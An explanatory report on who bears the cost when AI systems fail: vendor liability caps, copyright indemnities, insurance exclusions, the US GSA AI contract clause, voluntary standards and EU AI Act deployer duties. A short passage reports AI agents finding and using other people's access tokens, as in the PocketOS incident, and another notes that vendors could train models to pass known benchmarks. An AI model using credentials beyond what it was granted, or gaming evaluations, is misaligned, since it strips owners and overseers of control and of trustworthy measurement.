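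PromptArmor's *Vendors are Deflecting Liability for Anything 'AI'* collects other integrators' terms from 2026. In its image and video terms, ElevenLabs, which sells voice and video software, accepts no liability for output from other companies' models. Docker, whose tools package and run software, disclaims liability for an agent's actions "regardless of whether such actions were authorized, anticipated, or foreseeable". The customer must also defend Docker if a third party sues over what an agent did.

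Splunk, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, divides the risk more evenly. As PromptArmor reads its terms, Splunk is liable for defects in its AI features and for its own gross negligence, while its customers are liable for misconfiguration and for failing to have people review the agent's actions. Each side is therefore liable for roughly what it controls, which is closer to the division of responsibility that CoSAI recommends. Splunk's terms also show that a vendor can accept some liability for agents and stay in business.

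PromptArmor sells alerts about changes to vendors' terms, so it presumably picked striking examples. The examples show that such clauses exist, but not how common they are.

### Why copyright got an indemnity and wrong answers did not

In late 2023 Anthropic announced that it would protect its business customers against copyright claims. JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers* lists Microsoft, Adobe, Shutterstock, OpenAI, IBM and Google as companies that already offered such protection. Vendors did not go on to offer similar protection as widely for false statements, discrimination or agents that delete files.

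Copyright is probably the cheapest of these risks for a developer to take on. Rights holders sue the developer anyway, because it chose the training data. The legal argument is much the same for every customer, so the developer can reuse one defence in many cases. Customers' lawyers could also cite real lawsuits as grounds for refusing to approve a purchase, and once one developer offered an indemnity, its competitors had reason to match it.

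The harm from a false answer depends on what the deployer uses it for. An invented sentence might do no harm in a draft advertisement but a great deal in a medical note. In hiring, the employer's job posting and its recruiters' habits influence the result. With agents, most of the damage depends on permissions, as when PocketOS left a powerful token within its agent's reach. A developer that promised to pay for all these losses would also give its customers less reason to be careful, which economists call moral hazard.

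Vendors could limit moral hazard by attaching conditions to such cover, as developers did in copyright by refusing to pay for customers who switch off the filters. An integrator could promise to pay for a wrongful deletion only if the customer had kept human approval switched on and the agent had bypassed it. The integrator would then be insuring its own product's safeguards, which it can test. Moral hazard therefore doesn't explain why such cover hardly exists. The likelier reasons are that nobody knows how large the losses would be and that too few buyers have made this cover a condition of signing.

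The copyright indemnity leaves most lawsuits uncovered. Honigman's *The AI Insurance Gap and What It Means for Technology Contracts* cites a study by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which found that intellectual property and copyright claims made up just over 23% of litigation about generative AI. Their share of losses could be quite different, since one copyright suit can cost more than a thousand refunds.

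### The TermScout figures

The most quoted numbers on AI contracts come from TermScout, a company that certifies how fair technology contracts are. *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* (Mack, Stanford, 2025) compares AI vendors with software vendors generally.

| Share of contracts | AI vendors | Software generally |
|---|---|---|
| Cap the vendor's liability | 88% | 81% |
| Cap the customer's liability | 38% | 44% |
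| Warrant that the product matches its documentation | 17% | 42% |
| Promise to comply with all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |
| Claim more rights over customers' data than the service needs | 92% | 63% |

Only 33% of the AI vendors covered customers against intellectual property claims. The big developers offer this cover, so it appears to be much rarer among the smaller companies that many deployers buy from.

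Mack describes the AI contracts as "a sampling" and the wider data as coming from thousands of IT agreements on TermScout's platform, but does not say how many AI contracts there were or how they were chosen. The smallest sample that would produce all the AI percentages is 24 contracts (21 of 24 is 88%, 9 is 38%, 4 is 17%, 8 is 33% and 22 is 92%). Larger samples also fit, so 24 is a guess. If it is right, the widely cited gap between 88% and 81% amounts to one or two contracts, which is too small a difference to be meaningful.

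The evidence for a gap in warranties is stronger. If AI vendors gave this warranty as often as other software vendors, a random sample of 24 contracts would include four or fewer with the warranty only about 1% of the time. The sample was probably not random, and contracts on a certification platform may not be typical, but a 25-point difference is hard to explain by rounding or a few unusual contracts. Liability caps were normal long before AI, so the main contrast with ordinary software seems to be that AI vendors promise less about what the product will do.

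ConductAtlas' *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* (2026) found a similar clause at 281 of 343 online platforms, or 82%. These data are newer but cruder, because the platforms include the retailer Target and some of the clauses counted are general disclaimers rather than caps.

### A $2.4 million loss on a $60,000 contract

A wholesaler pays $60,000 a year for an agent that handles orders. The vendor installs a faulty update, and for a week the agent cancels good orders and erases records. The wholesaler loses $1.5 million in profit, spends $500,000 rebuilding its records and pays $400,000 to customers whose deliveries never came, for a total of $2.4 million.

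To recover anything under terms like Anthropic's, the wholesaler has to get past three obstacles:

1. It must show that the vendor broke a promise or was negligent. A vendor that sold the service "as is" promised very little.
2. It must show that the loss is of a kind the contract allows. Lost profits and lost data drop out, which leaves the $400,000, and the vendor may argue that this is an indirect loss too.
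3. It must accept the cap. One year's fees are $60,000, or 2.5% of the loss.

If an arbitrator finds that the whole loss is of a type the contract excludes, the wholesaler recovers nothing. It also recovers little if the failure comes early, because the cap counts only fees already paid. If it pays $5,000 a month and the failure comes after three months, it can recover at most $15,000, or 0.6% of the loss.

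A higher cap helps only up to the amount of loss that remains after the exclusions. The table is based on the assumptions that the wholesaler can prove its case and that the payments to customers count as a direct loss.

| Negotiated cap | Recovery with the exclusions unchanged | Recovery if lost profits and data also count |
|---|---|---|
| One year's fees ($60,000) | $60,000 (2.5%) | $60,000 (2.5%) |
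| Five years' fees ($300,000) | $300,000 (12.5%) | $300,000 (12.5%) |
| A fixed $1 million | $400,000 (17%) | $1,000,000 (42%) |
| No cap | $400,000 (17%) | $2,400,000 (100%) |

A buyer that negotiates a $1 million cap on the vendor's liability still can't recover losses that the contract excludes. Honigman therefore advises customers to exempt third-party claims over AI output from the exclusion for indirect losses. It also advises keeping the copyright indemnity outside the cap. Honigman believes most agreements put the indemnity under the cap, but the standard terms of OpenAI and Anthropic already leave it outside, so this advice matters mainly for contracts with smaller vendors.

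Honigman thinks customers have more leverage than vendors admit. Very large customers probably do, though even they can't always get the liability cap removed. The US government's April 2026 version of the OpenAI agreement removed the customer's duty to indemnify OpenAI but kept the cap at 12 months' payments, adding exceptions for fraud and for injury or death caused by negligence.

For the wholesaler, negotiating a higher cap may not be worth the legal fees. Forty hours of a lawyer's time at $400 an hour costs $16,000, more than a quarter of the annual fee. If the chance of such a loss is 1% a year, raising the cap from $60,000 to $300,000 is worth about $2,400 a year, so recovering the legal fees would take almost seven years. Small customers can therefore reasonably accept bad terms, which is one reason such terms persist.

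### The vendors' case for caps

Vendors also have a serious argument, because a developer that receives $60,000 often cannot tell whether the customer is using its model to write advertisements or approve loans, and so cannot charge for the difference in risk.

A hypothetical vendor has 1,000 customers who each pay $60,000 a year. One hundred of them use the model for risky decisions, and each of those customers has a 2% chance per year of losing $2.4 million. The other 900 face no such risk. If the vendor had to pay for every loss, it would need an average of $4.8 million a year. Spread over all its customers, that is $4,800 each, a price rise of 8%. The 900 safe customers would be paying for somebody else's risk, and some would move to a cheaper vendor that offered no cover. If all 900 left, the remaining 100 would each have to pay an extra $48,000, a rise of 80%.

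Losses could also be much higher than the average, because one faulty version of a model could cause the loss at all 100 risky customers in the same month. The vendor would then owe $240 million, four times its annual revenue, and would probably go bankrupt before it had paid them. Honigman adds that the policies vendors buy to cover failures in their products often exclude invented facts, infringement and leaks of data through output. Vendors that cannot insure these risks have good reason to cap their liability for them.

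This argument is convincing against unlimited liability for every use, but weaker as a case for capping liability at one year's fees however the customer uses the model. Developers know more about their customers' purposes than the argument implies. OpenAI sells separate products for healthcare and finance. Anthropic has additional requirements for high-risk uses, and its terms oblige customers to answer reasonable questions about how they use the model. With that information, a vendor could offer customers who need a higher cap one at a higher price. It could also limit the total it would pay for any single faulty version of the model, which would protect it from bankruptcy.

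A low cap also gives the vendor less reason to test. If a $100,000 test could have caught the faulty update, it would have saved the wholesaler $2.4 million but saved the vendor at most $60,000 in damages to this customer. The test would be worth the money to the vendor only if the same fault would hurt several customers or drive them away.

### Which insurance policies might pay

The wholesaler can try to claim on its own insurance for losses it cannot recover from its vendor. Honigman reviews the usual policies and finds a gap in each.

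| Policy | What it usually covers | Problem for a deployer |
|---|---|---|
| General liability | Injury, damage to property, and harms such as defamation | The insurer may have added a generative AI exclusion |
| Cyber | Data breaches and attacks on networks | A model that simply gets things wrong is neither |
| Technology errors and omissions | Failures in technology that a company supplies to others | A company that uses somebody else's AI supplies no technology |
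| Professional liability | Mistakes in work such as medicine, law or finance | May exclude reliance on another company's AI |
| Directors' and officers' | Claims against the people who run the company | Some insurers can exclude any claim arising from AI |

The general liability exclusions come from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a unit of the data company Verisk that writes standard wording for US insurers. Since January 2026, insurers have been able to add ISO wording that removes cover for injuries, property damage and harms such as defamation when generative AI gives rise to them. ISO defines the technology so broadly that nearly any system able to produce text, images, audio, video or code would count. Honigman reports that several major insurers have adopted these or similar exclusions.

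The exclusions are optional, so two companies with policies that look the same may have different cover. A deployer should check its policy for these exclusions at every renewal.

AI exclusions in general liability policies would have made little difference to most of the companies whose failures made the news. Air Canada overcharged a passenger, Deloitte refunded a fee and PocketOS lost access to its data. General liability policies do not usually cover purely financial losses like these, whether or not AI is involved. The exclusions matter more when a model's output injures someone or damages their reputation. A hospital could face such a claim if its software drops an allergy from a note, and so could a company whose chatbot falsely accuses a customer of fraud. The hospital would have an even wider gap in its cover if its professional liability policy also excluded AI.

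Insurers have paid some AI claims. According to early reports cited by Honigman, one in five commercial insurers recorded an AI-related loss in 2025, and policies fully covered about half of those losses. That is better than the list of gaps would suggest, perhaps because many of the policies predated the exclusions. Much of the alarm about coverage comes from a study that Gallagher Re, a broker, wrote with MIT and Testudo, an AI insurance start-up. Gallagher Re and Testudo both gain if companies decide that their existing cover is inadequate.

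The vendor's insurance also matters, because an indemnity is useful only if the vendor can pay it. OpenAI or Google can probably pay for a copyright case out of its own funds, but a 20-person integrator probably can't. Deployers often ask small vendors like this for a certificate of insurance, but the certificate shows only that a policy exists, not that it covers invented facts or biased output. Honigman recommends asking about those risks by name. A deployer that the vendor adds to its own policy needs to make the same check, because the policy's exclusions then apply to the deployer too.

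### Do insurers inspect controls or withdraw?

Besides paying for losses, insurance could give deployers a reason to prevent them. Insurers have long given businesses discounts for sprinklers and burglar alarms, which prevent damage the insurer would otherwise pay for. An insurer of AI could likewise charge a deployer less for keeping independent backups, limiting its agents' permissions and retesting after every model change. Such discounts would be especially useful where contracts leave nobody able to pay for the harm.

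So far, examples of insurers withdrawing cover are much easier to find than examples of insurers inspecting how companies use AI. ISO's exclusion depends on what caused the harm, not on how carefully the company used the system, so a hospital that ran a six-month silent trial loses the same cover as one that did no testing. Honigman argues that insurers prefer broad exclusions to tailored prices when they cannot measure a risk, and that uneven regulation has left them without a clear standard of care.

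Large losses are so rare that insurers would struggle to tell careful deployers from careless ones by their claims. Suppose an insurer covers 100 careful deployers, each with a 1% chance of a large loss per year, and 100 careless ones, each with a 2% chance. It would expect one loss a year from the first group and two from the second, but in about four years out of ten, the careful group would have at least as many losses as the careless one. The insurer would need a decade or more to tell the groups apart, and by then the deployers would be using quite different models. Insurers could learn faster by pooling their claims or by counting near misses, which are far more common than large losses.

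Some insurers now sell separate AI policies or add AI cover to existing ones, but Honigman describes these products as new and little used. The best-known attempt to tie cover to inspection is AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents from the start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. An auditor checks an agent against the standard, and the results help an insurer decide whether to cover it and at what price. This gives the agent's seller a reason to fix faults before a customer finds them, and gives a small deployer some evidence it could not afford to produce itself.

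A certificate covers the agent that the auditor tested, but much of the danger comes from what a deployer connects to it. Even a perfect score for Cursor would not have revealed the token in PocketOS's files. To price that risk, an insurer would have to check the deployer's credentials and backups repeatedly, because an employee can create a new token in a minute.

Large companies can also use a captive, an insurer that a business owns to cover its own risks. Honigman suggests using captives to collect data on AI incidents and to make good governance a condition of cover. A captive can access the company's logs and records of near misses, which outside insurers rarely see, so it is well placed to reward departments that control their AI agents properly. But unless the captive buys reinsurance, the corporate group still bears every loss itself.

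## US federal buying rules and voluntary standards

Most deployers accept a vendor's standard contract because negotiating changes isn't worthwhile. The US government buys enough to write its own terms. The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other federal agencies use to place orders, and in 2026 it wrote three versions of an AI clause for them, GSAR 552.239-7001. The agency placing the order is the deployer, and the contractor is its vendor. Across the three versions, GSA kept most of its demands about data but gave up its broadest claim to decide how agencies may use a model.

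### The March draft and the June revision

The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), came out on 6 March and would override any conflicting term in a vendor's contract. The government would own whatever its staff put into an AI system and whatever the system produced, and vendors could not train models on any of it. Before replacing a model, the contractor would have to make a "reasonable effort" to let the agency run a new major version alongside the old one for 30 days. A similar term would be useful to a bank that wanted to retest a complaint-drafting tool, since developers' standard contracts promise far less notice, if any.

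Industry heavily criticized other parts of the draft, and GSA published a revision on 17 June. The table is based on the March text and two law firms' comparisons, one by Crowell & Moring and the other *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026).

| | March draft | June revision |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | GSA schedule contracts for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities" | Any GSA contract in which a language model processes government data, except for common products and incidental uses |
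| Permitted uses | "Any lawful Government purpose" | The purposes and work defined in the contract |
| Foreign models | Banned, including foreign components | Contractors must "maximize" use of US-controlled models; incidental foreign parts allowed if they add no security or foreign-control risk |
| Suppliers | Contractor answers for every company that provides, operates or licenses the AI | Four roles, each with its own clause |
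| Cost of removing a system after termination for political bias | Contractor pays, with no cap | Contractor pays only after written notice and a failure to fix the problem, up to a cap |
| Trade secrets | No specific protection | No duty to disclose source code, model weights or trade secrets |
| Political neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to ensure it | Contractor must ensure it |

Under the March draft licence, an AI system could not have refused a request because of the vendor's "discretionary policies", so the vendor's usage policy would have done little to restrict an agency acting within the law. But the draft did not require vendors to retrain a model or alter its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. A model could therefore have kept refusals it learned in training, though the vendor would presumably have had to remove any such filter it had added on top.

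The ban on foreign components posed a practical problem because developers often build new models from older ones, by fine-tuning them or by training a small model to imitate a large one. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association whose members include Microsoft, Salesforce and OpenAI, told GSA that these methods obscure where a model came from. It said that even the softer June version would force companies to trace origins that nobody had recorded.

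Only the neutrality rule became stricter in June. It comes from a July 2025 executive order that tells agencies to buy only language models that follow "unbiased AI principles". Contractors could not deliberately build ideological judgements into a model, for instance through the choice of training data. ACT, a group that represents small software companies, objected in its *Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026) that every developer has to choose its training data. The government could also test a model with secret benchmarks, which it had to reveal only when it was ending the contract over the results. A vendor can't fix a fault without knowing how the customer measures it, although a vendor that knew the exact questions could train its model to pass them.

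### The version now in force

Comments closed on 3 August. At the end of September GSA issued a third version of the clause as a class deviation, which lets it depart from its regulations for a whole group of contracts before it finishes formal rulemaking. Contracting officers could use the clause at once, and it became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert by the law firm Wiley, adds that GSA planned to include the clause in its main schedule contracts in a 6 November update. The formal rulemaking has no date yet, so the text could change again.

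The clause now applies only when the government is buying AI, and no longer when a contractor uses AI internally, unless the contracting officer decides otherwise. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), it expressly covers AI-enabled document and productivity tools. This addresses an inconsistency ACT had found in the June draft, which might have exempted ChatGPT as a "common commercial product" while still covering a specialised medical model.

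Most of the neutrality language has gone. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have the model put accuracy and objectivity first when it answers factual questions. Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law at George Washington University, welcomed the change with "Hallelujah" (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). But the government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase that Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said people could interpret very differently. The government may also suspend use of a model at any time, whereas in June a suspension was to last only until the contractor had fixed the problem.

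A contractor must report within seven calendar days a change that materially worsens a model's bias, safeguards or accuracy. That is better than most private customers get, but an assistant that answers 2,000 questions a day could give 14,000 answers before the report is due.

If the government terminates an order for cause, the contractor owes the agency at most 25% of the order's value towards the cost of decommissioning the system. The March draft contained nothing about compensating a member of the public who lost a benefit because the system gave a wrong answer, and the main changes since then concern other matters. Despite being such a large customer, the government used its bargaining power mainly to protect its data and its control over the system, and left harm to third parties to general law.

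### One assistant and its suppliers

A flow-down clause is a term that a contractor must repeat in its contracts with its own suppliers. Suppose an eight-person company sells an agency an assistant that answers employees' questions about travel rules. The June revision would have sorted the companies behind it into four roles:

- The LLM developer is the company that trained the model.
- The LLM system operator is the cloud company that hosts and runs it.
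- The LLM system integrator is the consultancy that writes the instructions and connects the travel manual.
- The LLM service provider is the eight-person company, which delivers the finished product to the agency's staff.

As the main contractor, the small company would have had to identify each supplier's role and get it to accept the matching clause. The consultancy would probably agree, because it wants the work. The cloud company and the developer sell to thousands of customers on standard terms and have little reason to change them for a customer that spends $30,000 a year. If they refused, the small company could drop its bid, or sign the government contract and be responsible for meeting terms its suppliers had not accepted.

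The Business Software Alliance described this as making requirements "flow up", because the contractor would be imposing terms on a far more powerful company. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) gives the example that contractors would have to certify, within 30 days of winning a contract, whether anyone had configured the model to comply with foreign laws or policies. Developers typically do not tell their customers this.

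A typical ACT member has fewer than ten developers and no in-house lawyer. If the travel assistant brings in $200,000 at a 10% profit margin, the company earns $20,000. Ten hours of a lawyer's time on each of the three supplier agreements, at $400 an hour, would cost $12,000, or 60% of the profit, and the suppliers might still say no.

These groups represent sellers, who benefit from lighter obligations, but the developers' standard terms support their argument on this point. Their proposed remedies are more self-interested. The Business Software Alliance wanted the clause to cover only developers, which would suit its many members that build products on other companies' models. Nvidia, which publishes its own models, wrote that obligations "should follow the data, not the model's authorship".

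GSA moved towards Nvidia's position. The final clause drops the four roles and defines a subcontractor as any supplier that handles government data in connection with the contract. The flow-down applies to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor the model. In the travel example, the cloud company is covered because it runs the model on the agency's questions. The developer may not be covered if it never receives the conversations, as with Claude on Amazon Bedrock. But if the small company buys access directly from the developer, the developer handles the data and the earlier problem returns.

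This spares some small contractors their hardest negotiation, but the clause may put no duty on the developer to correct faults in the model itself. The contractor must make reasonable efforts to "design, train, and configure" the model for accuracy, but only the developer can train it. The contractor can choose a better model or write better instructions.

The contractor also has to use its "best efforts" to vet subcontractors, report material violations within 72 hours, and show its compliance through contract terms passed down to subcontractors, suppliers' attestations (signed statements that they comply) and records of its checks. Getting an attestation is easier than renegotiating a contract, but it is still a vendor's assurance about itself. Most British financial firms already rely on such assurances.

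A 2025 defence law requires the Pentagon to publish a list of the clauses it can require in subcontracts for commercial products, and bars it from requiring any others. The Business Software Alliance argues that once the list exists, a contractor could have to pass the GSA clause on to its suppliers for a civilian agency's order but not for a Pentagon order under the same GSA contract.

GSA could solve much of the leverage problem by negotiating directly with the few large developers and cloud companies. Each would sign one set of federal terms that would apply whenever any contractor used its model for government work. This would spare hundreds of small companies from asking for the same terms and being refused. The plan is plausible because the government already has its own version of OpenAI's agreement.

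### The documents agencies must request

The clause puts into contracts a policy that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, had set in two memoranda. M-25-22, from April 2025, covers AI purchases generally. It tells agencies to favour American AI, avoid dependence on one vendor, and stop vendors from training their commercial models on non-public government data without consent. M-26-04, from December 2025, applies the neutrality order to language models. Agencies must ask vendors for at least:

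- an acceptable use policy, which sets out what users may and may not do with the model;
- a model, system or data card, which summarises the training, tests, risks and limitations;
- resources for users, such as tutorials or guides;
- a way for users to report outputs that break the principles.

Agencies can ask for more where they need it, including test results and details of changes that another company made to the model.

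On 28 December, the federal government will stop requiring vendors of certified hospital software to disclose how their predictive tools work. A federal agency buying a drafting assistant will therefore have a stronger claim to documentation than a hospital buying a sepsis alert, even though a faulty alert can do far more harm.

Documents help only if somebody acts on them. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 described the model finding and using other people's access tokens, and two months later Cursor's agent did the same at PocketOS. An agency that received this card would have had good reason to check which credentials its agents could reach, but it would have met the documentation requirement even if it had filed the card away.

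### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The proposed licence for "any lawful Government purpose" appeared about a week after the government broke with Anthropic over almost the same words. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) also notes this sequence. Anthropic had held a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million since July 2025. In early 2026 the department demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved.

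The department held that the law and the chain of command determine what the armed forces may do, and that a supplier should not be able to veto a lawful operation. It also denied wanting to use Claude for either excluded purpose. Anthropic replied that current models were not reliable enough to choose targets alone. It added that the law had not caught up with AI's ability to assemble a detailed picture of someone's life from data the government can legally buy.

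If existing law already prevents the two uses effectively, the exceptions barely restrict the department and add little protection for the public. Otherwise, they matter a great deal, but a private company is then setting limits that Congress has not set. People who distrust the government to restrain itself will tend to side with Anthropic, and those who distrust unelected executives will tend to side with the department.

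On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department moved to label the company a supply chain risk, a label that also restricts defence contractors' use of its products. Anthropic sued in two courts. In March Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the president's order and one version of the label, but the federal appeals court in Washington has since backed the department's removal of Anthropic from its supply chain. According to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*, the court read the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act broadly, and contractors may now be more careful about publicising disputes with the department. If so, other buyers will learn less about which uses a developer has refused to support.

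In an ordinary sale, either side can withdraw if they disagree about permitted uses. The Pentagon, unlike an airline or a hospital, could also put pressure on Anthropic's other customers. A defence contractor that had built a product on Claude had to plan for a replacement even if the product worked well, so an exit plan has to cover political disputes as well as technical failures.

Even a vendor that wins a usage restriction may struggle to enforce it. ACT, which supported Anthropic in court, pointed out that the June revision gave contractors no clear right to inspect government data and check whether an agency was staying within its licence. The government has good reasons to keep its data private, but a developer that cannot see how a customer uses its model has to rely on the model's refusals or the customer's assurances.

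### Three voluntary standards

Private buyers rarely have the government's bargaining power, but they can ask vendors to follow a published standard. Three standards are especially relevant to companies that buy AI.

| | NIST AI Risk Management Framework (2023) | ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | IEEE 3119 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written for | Any organisation that builds or uses AI | Any organisation that builds, supplies or uses AI | Buyers, mainly in government |
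| Main content | Four functions: govern, map, measure and manage | A management system with policies, risk and impact assessments, internal audits and corrections | Steps from defining the problem to monitoring the contract |
| On bought-in AI | Policies for suppliers' risks, contingency plans and regular monitoring | Divide responsibilities with suppliers and customers | Evaluate the vendor and its product separately |
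| Certificate | None from NIST | Yes, from independent certification bodies | Not its main purpose; it guides a purchase |

NIST, the US government's standards institute, covers supplier risks in three parts of its framework. Under "govern", an organisation sets policies for third-party risks and prepares for failures in high-risk systems it has bought. Under "map", it identifies the risks of every component, including other companies' software and data. Under "manage", it keeps monitoring those components, including pre-trained models. For a travel company with a customer service chatbot, that could mean listing the chatbot's integrator, host and developer, rehearsing a return to human staff, and rerunning old cancellation requests every month. The framework is voluntary and sets no pass mark, so a buyer learns very little from a vendor's claim to follow it unless the vendor also shows the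 results.

The framework's vocabulary is used more widely than its methods. GSA based the four roles in its June revision on the framework, and the final clause still uses the framework's names for tasks, such as AI design and AI deployment, to define which subcontractors it covers.

ISO/IEC 42001 is the voluntary standard for which vendors can show a certificate. An outside auditor checks that the organisation has assigned responsibilities, assessed its risks and the effects on people, audited itself and corrected the problems it found. An organisation can leave out some of the standard's 38 controls if it justifies the decision. A certificate usually lasts three years, with yearly checks.

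The certificate is evidence that the organisation had these procedures and was following them at the time of the audit. It does not show that a particular model gives correct answers, because the standard sets no minimum accuracy. A vendor of hiring software could be certified even if its product passed women at 70% of the rate for men, provided the vendor had assessed that risk and dealt with it under its own rules. A buyer should also check that the certificate's scope includes the product on offer, since a vendor may have certified its older software but not its new agent. AIUC-1, the standard that some insurers use, does involve testing the agent itself.

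Under IEEE 3119, a standard from the engineering association IEEE, the buyer defines the problem it wants to solve and decides whether AI is suitable before looking at products. It then evaluates the vendor and the product in separate steps, negotiates the contract and monitors the vendor's performance. Separate evaluations are useful because a well-run company can sell a model that does not work on a particular hospital's patients. But the standard does not require vendors to accept a buyer's terms, so a small buyer may follow every step properly and still end up with the vendor's usual contract.

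There is little evidence that any of the three reduces harm. A good study would compare similar companies with and without the standard and count the same kinds of failure at both, but companies do not agree on what an AI incident is. Certified companies might also report more failures because they look for them. EY's finding that companies with a full set of agent controls stopped more incorrect actions is roughly the closest evidence available, and it has the same weakness. A standard can plausibly help a company that has no inventory of its AI and no one responsible for it, since the company would have to create an inventory and assign an owner. It would probably help less at a company like Deloitte Australia, which already had rules on AI use but did not follow them.

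Companies also tend to approve a platform once and then not review its individual uses. Since early 2025, for example, most Australian federal agencies have had to publish a statement on how they use AI, but the statement only has to give broad categories of use, not a list of systems and tasks. An agency can truthfully report that it uses a vetted assistant for workplace productivity when one employee is using it to tidy meeting notes and another to summarise medical evidence for a benefits appeal. Vetting the platform covers things like where the data goes and who can log in, but not whether the summary leaves out a doctor's letter.

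The employment department missed Deloitte's false citations because of the same gap, as it had examined only the code analysis. Australia revised its policy in December 2025, and agencies now have to build internal registers of their AI uses and assess the impact of the more significant ones. The benefits summaries would appear in a register only if the employee or a manager recognised them as a new use and reported them.

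## Legal duties on deployers in the European Union and Colorado

Unlike a voluntary standard, legislation can bind a vendor and its customer whatever their contract says. In 2024, the European Union and Colorado each passed a broad law on high-risk AI that gave duties to both the companies that build such systems and those that use them. The EU has since postponed its main deployer duties until December 2027. Colorado repealed its law before it took effect and replaced it with a narrower one that applies from 1 January 2027.

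### What the AI Act requires of deployers

The EU's AI Act counts some uses of AI as high-risk, among them recruitment, credit scoring and many medical devices. The heaviest duties fall on the provider, usually the company that built the system. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* gives the deployer's duties. A deployer of a high-risk system must:

- follow the provider's instructions for use;
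- assign human oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it;
- make sure that the input data is relevant and sufficiently representative, as far as the deployer controls that data;
- monitor the system, suspend it if it seems to endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, and report serious incidents immediately, first to the provider and then to the authorities;
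- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, as far as the deployer controls them;
- inform workers and their representatives before using the system in the workplace, and tell people when it makes or helps to make decisions about them.

Six months is a short time to keep evidence of discrimination. The age claims against Workday go back more than two years before Mobley sued, and an employer that kept logs for only six months would have deleted most of the logs from that period before he filed.

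Deployers may also struggle to prove that they have human oversight. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that many companies cite an organisational chart as proof. Better evidence would be a named reviewer, a rule for when that person steps in, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

Some deployers must also assess how a system could affect people's fundamental rights before they first use it. This duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. It does not cover a private employer that uses AI to screen job applicants.

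### How a retailer could become a provider

Suppose a German furniture retailer with 600 employees and a turnover of €100 million buys software that an integrator built on a licensed language model to grade job applicants. The retailer is a deployer of a high-risk system, even if a recruiter reads every application. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) notes that the European Commission's draft guidelines do not exempt systems with a human in the loop. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* adds that human involvement can help show that a system does only narrow or preparatory tasks, but grading candidates is more than that. New York City's Local Law 144, by contrast, lets an employer avoid an audit by giving the software's grade less weight.

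The retailer's role depends on what it does next:

- If it sets the required skills for each job, as the vendor intended, it remains a deployer.
- If it puts its own name on the grader, it becomes the provider, although a contract can leave the provider's duties with the vendor.
- If it retrains the grader on records of the people it hired in the past, it probably becomes the provider. Retraining counts as a substantial modification if the vendor's original assessment did not plan for it and it affects whether the system complies with the Act.
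- If it drops the product and builds its own CV-sifting agent on a general model, it becomes the provider.

A provider must manage the system's risks, check its training data, write technical documentation, test its accuracy, assess its conformity with the Act and register it in an EU database. A retailer with a small HR department could hardly do this alone. The original vendor must help, including by supplying documentation and access for testing, unless it has ruled out high-risk use. Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the company that supplies the model inside it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and help the provider needs to comply.

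This gives the retailer a stronger position than the small federal contractor that has to persuade a large developer to accept new terms. A developer that refuses to sign could itself face a fine. But a developer may prohibit high-risk uses rather than negotiate with thousands of small customers.

The boundaries remain uncertain. Schnurr notes that in June 2026 the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the supply chain.

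### What applies in December 2026

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the duties for high-risk systems were due to apply.

| Rule | Original date | Position now |
|---|---|---|
| AI literacy | 2 February 2025 | In force, but softer |
| Banned practices, such as inferring employees' emotions | 2 February 2025 | In force; a ban on non-consensual sexual images and child abuse material followed on 2 December 2026 |
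| Transparency, such as labelling deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | In force |
| Deployer duties, rights assessments and role changes for uses such as recruitment and credit | 2 August 2026 | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| The same rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |

The literacy duty originally required companies to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff understood AI well enough. Companies now have to "take measures to support" the development of AI literacy, but do not have to guarantee that any employee reaches a particular level. A short course would probably be enough for the retailer's recruiters, though the company is still expected by law to consider who will use the system and whom it will be used on.

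COBALT, a law firm, notes that the transparency duties were not postponed with the rest. These duties will affect most deployers less than the name suggests, because the provider is responsible for designing a chatbot so that people know they are dealing with AI. Deployers must disclose deepfakes and some AI-written text on matters of public interest.

The postponement may last much longer than a year for software already on sale. If a vendor first sells a hiring system before 2 December 2027, the high-risk duties will not apply to the vendor or its customers until the system's design changes significantly. The exemption also covers later copies of the same system. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make such systems comply.

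This gives vendors a reason to launch early and then leave the design alone. But few products built on licensed models can stay unchanged for long, because developers retire old models. The amendment does not specify whether replacing one model with another changes the design significantly.

The Omnibus also cut the retailer's maximum fine for breaking the deployer duties from €15 million to €3 million. The maximum is normally €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Small and medium-sized companies face the lower of the two, and the Omnibus extended this to somewhat larger companies, generally those with fewer than 750 employees.

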